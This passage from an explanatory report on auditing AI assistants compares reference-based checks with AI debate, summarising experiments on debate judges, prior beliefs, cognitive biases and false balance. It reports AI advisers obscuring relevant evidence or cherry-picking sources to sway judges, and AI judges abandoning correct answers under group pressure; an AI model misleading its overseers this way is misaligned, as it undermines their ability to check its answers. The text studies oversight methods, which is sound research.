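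Developers who obtained the questions could train on them, so the auditor should replace them regularly. The set should also include settled questions on politically charged subjects, such as whether approved genetically modified crops are as safe to eat as other crops. These test whether an assistant adds a second side whenever a topic sounds political.

### Comparing several references

When nobody has classified a question, an auditor can test the answer against the count of sources, the weight of evidence and expert consensus. If all three tests produce the same verdict, the auditor accepts that verdict. If the verdicts differ, a person reviews the answer.

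In the invented example from the start, these references gave claim A shares of 70%, 95% and 97%. The results for an answer with ten citations would be:

| Citations for A | Count | Weight | Consensus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Flag: too few for A |
| 5 to 7 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Review |
| 8 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Review |
| 9 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Pass |
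| 10 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Review |

When the tests disagree, the pattern can help the reviewer decide what to check first. If an answer passes only against the count, the pool may be full of copies or weak studies. If it passes against the weight of evidence but not against consensus, experts may not yet have accepted newer results, as happened with stomach ulcers.

It makes sense to review an answer that cites ten sources for A and none for B, because you can't tell from the counts whether the missing evidence matters. The reviewer can test this by adding that evidence and checking whether a judge's view changes.

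The method fails when all three references share an error. That could have happened in the β amyloid case, where specialists had read the same papers and reviews that the auditor would rely on. A campaign can also sabotage the method by planting copied pages to change the count. This can't make a good answer fail outright, but it can send so many good answers to review that the reviewers fall behind.

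### Debate between two AI advocates

Another way to find missing evidence is to give someone a reason to bring it up. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. OpenAI suggested this as a remedy for cherry-picked references.

Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors human judges made in earlier experiments of this kind happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent would have an incentive to point that evidence out.

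In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on people with strong prior beliefs. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o, using reference sources, played the advocates and the single adviser, which argued for the correct answer about half the time. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each three-round session.

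| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Single adviser: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

There were 448 sessions of each kind. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates. Among sceptical judges, however, the difference between debate and the single adviser could have been due to chance.

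An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak rival, since most assistants do better than that. The published results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of those with an incorrect one. If an adviser is correct with probability r, and judges react in the same way, their accuracy will be

0.37 + 0.47r.

This exceeds debate's 70.1% once r is above about 0.70. If an assistant is usually right, debating every answer could therefore make users less accurate overall, even though it helps on the questions the assistant gets wrong.

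An experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, fits this estimate. They told 192 participants that a model was usually but not always right, and gave them questions on which its first answer was correct three times out of four. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. Reading both arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69%), but it did help when the model was wrong. It also made participants less willing to move towards the model's answer, and their final probabilities were less accurate overall.

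### Judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined prior beliefs more directly. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both advocates, and each person judged only one debate. The five experiments included 507 people in total.

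Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve accuracy (51.3% to 48.8%). This is good evidence that debate can correct a mistaken belief, but more than four judges in ten still chose the wrong answer. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups voted and the researchers weighted the votes.

An auditor who uses AI judges to save money has less reason for confidence. When the models were assigned no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that drop. When copies of the same model discussed a verdict, copies in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

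Judges also respond to things that have nothing to do with the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. Both sides had the same facts and the same number of turns. Changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

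In the same study, judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with the same speaking order in every version, so the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier. An auditor can check whether order matters by running each debate in both orders.

### Is equal time a form of false balance?

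A debate gives a false claim as many turns as a true one, which looks like the staged disagreement that misled Koehler's participants about how much experts agreed. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Detection* that when their AI debate system reached the wrong verdict, its explanation could reinforce people's misconceptions even alongside an accurate explanation from a human.

Defenders of debate reply that a balanced news story presents both positions without deciding between them, whereas a debate judge sees each side answer the other and must reach a verdict. Equal time in a debate helps the judge decide, and the verdict can be as lopsided as the evidence. An auditor can also publish the verdict and the reasons without showing readers the whole debate.

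The results from Rahman and colleagues give some support to this reply. Among mainstream judges who started with the right answer, 13% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 9% when a single adviser correctly agreed with them and 60% when a single adviser argued for the false answer. Hearing the false side in a debate therefore did much less harm than hearing it alone, and only slightly more than not hearing it. The 9% comes from 68 sessions, so the true harm from giving both sides equal time could be larger or smaller.

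There is weaker evidence that rebuttals make the difference. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, AI judges did about as well, and most of the benefit came from the critic's first response. Those judges were assessing code and logic puzzles, where they could check an objection themselves, so rebuttals may matter more when a judge has to weigh conflicting studies. Having to reach a verdict isn't enough to make the difference, since Recchia's participants also had to choose an answer.

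Debate also requires someone to decide which positions get an advocate, and Stray's approval method has the same difficulty. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which uses a measure similar to Stray's, assumes that each issue has two main sides and calls choosing the sides a harder problem.

On factual questions, an auditor can avoid much of the false balance by letting the second model agree with the first. In a test by Elasky and colleagues, one model proposed an answer and a critic either accepted or challenged it, so neither had to defend a position it had rated false. With three of the five pairs of models tested, judges did better than with the proposer alone, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The other two pairs produced no gain. Their critics were no better than the judges at spotting errors, and the judges tended to summarise the critics' objections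 instead of checking them.

A critic of this kind could also act as the searcher in the added-evidence test. If it found nothing important missing, it could report that. Any objection it raised would count against the answer only if that objection changed a competent judge's conclusion or confidence.
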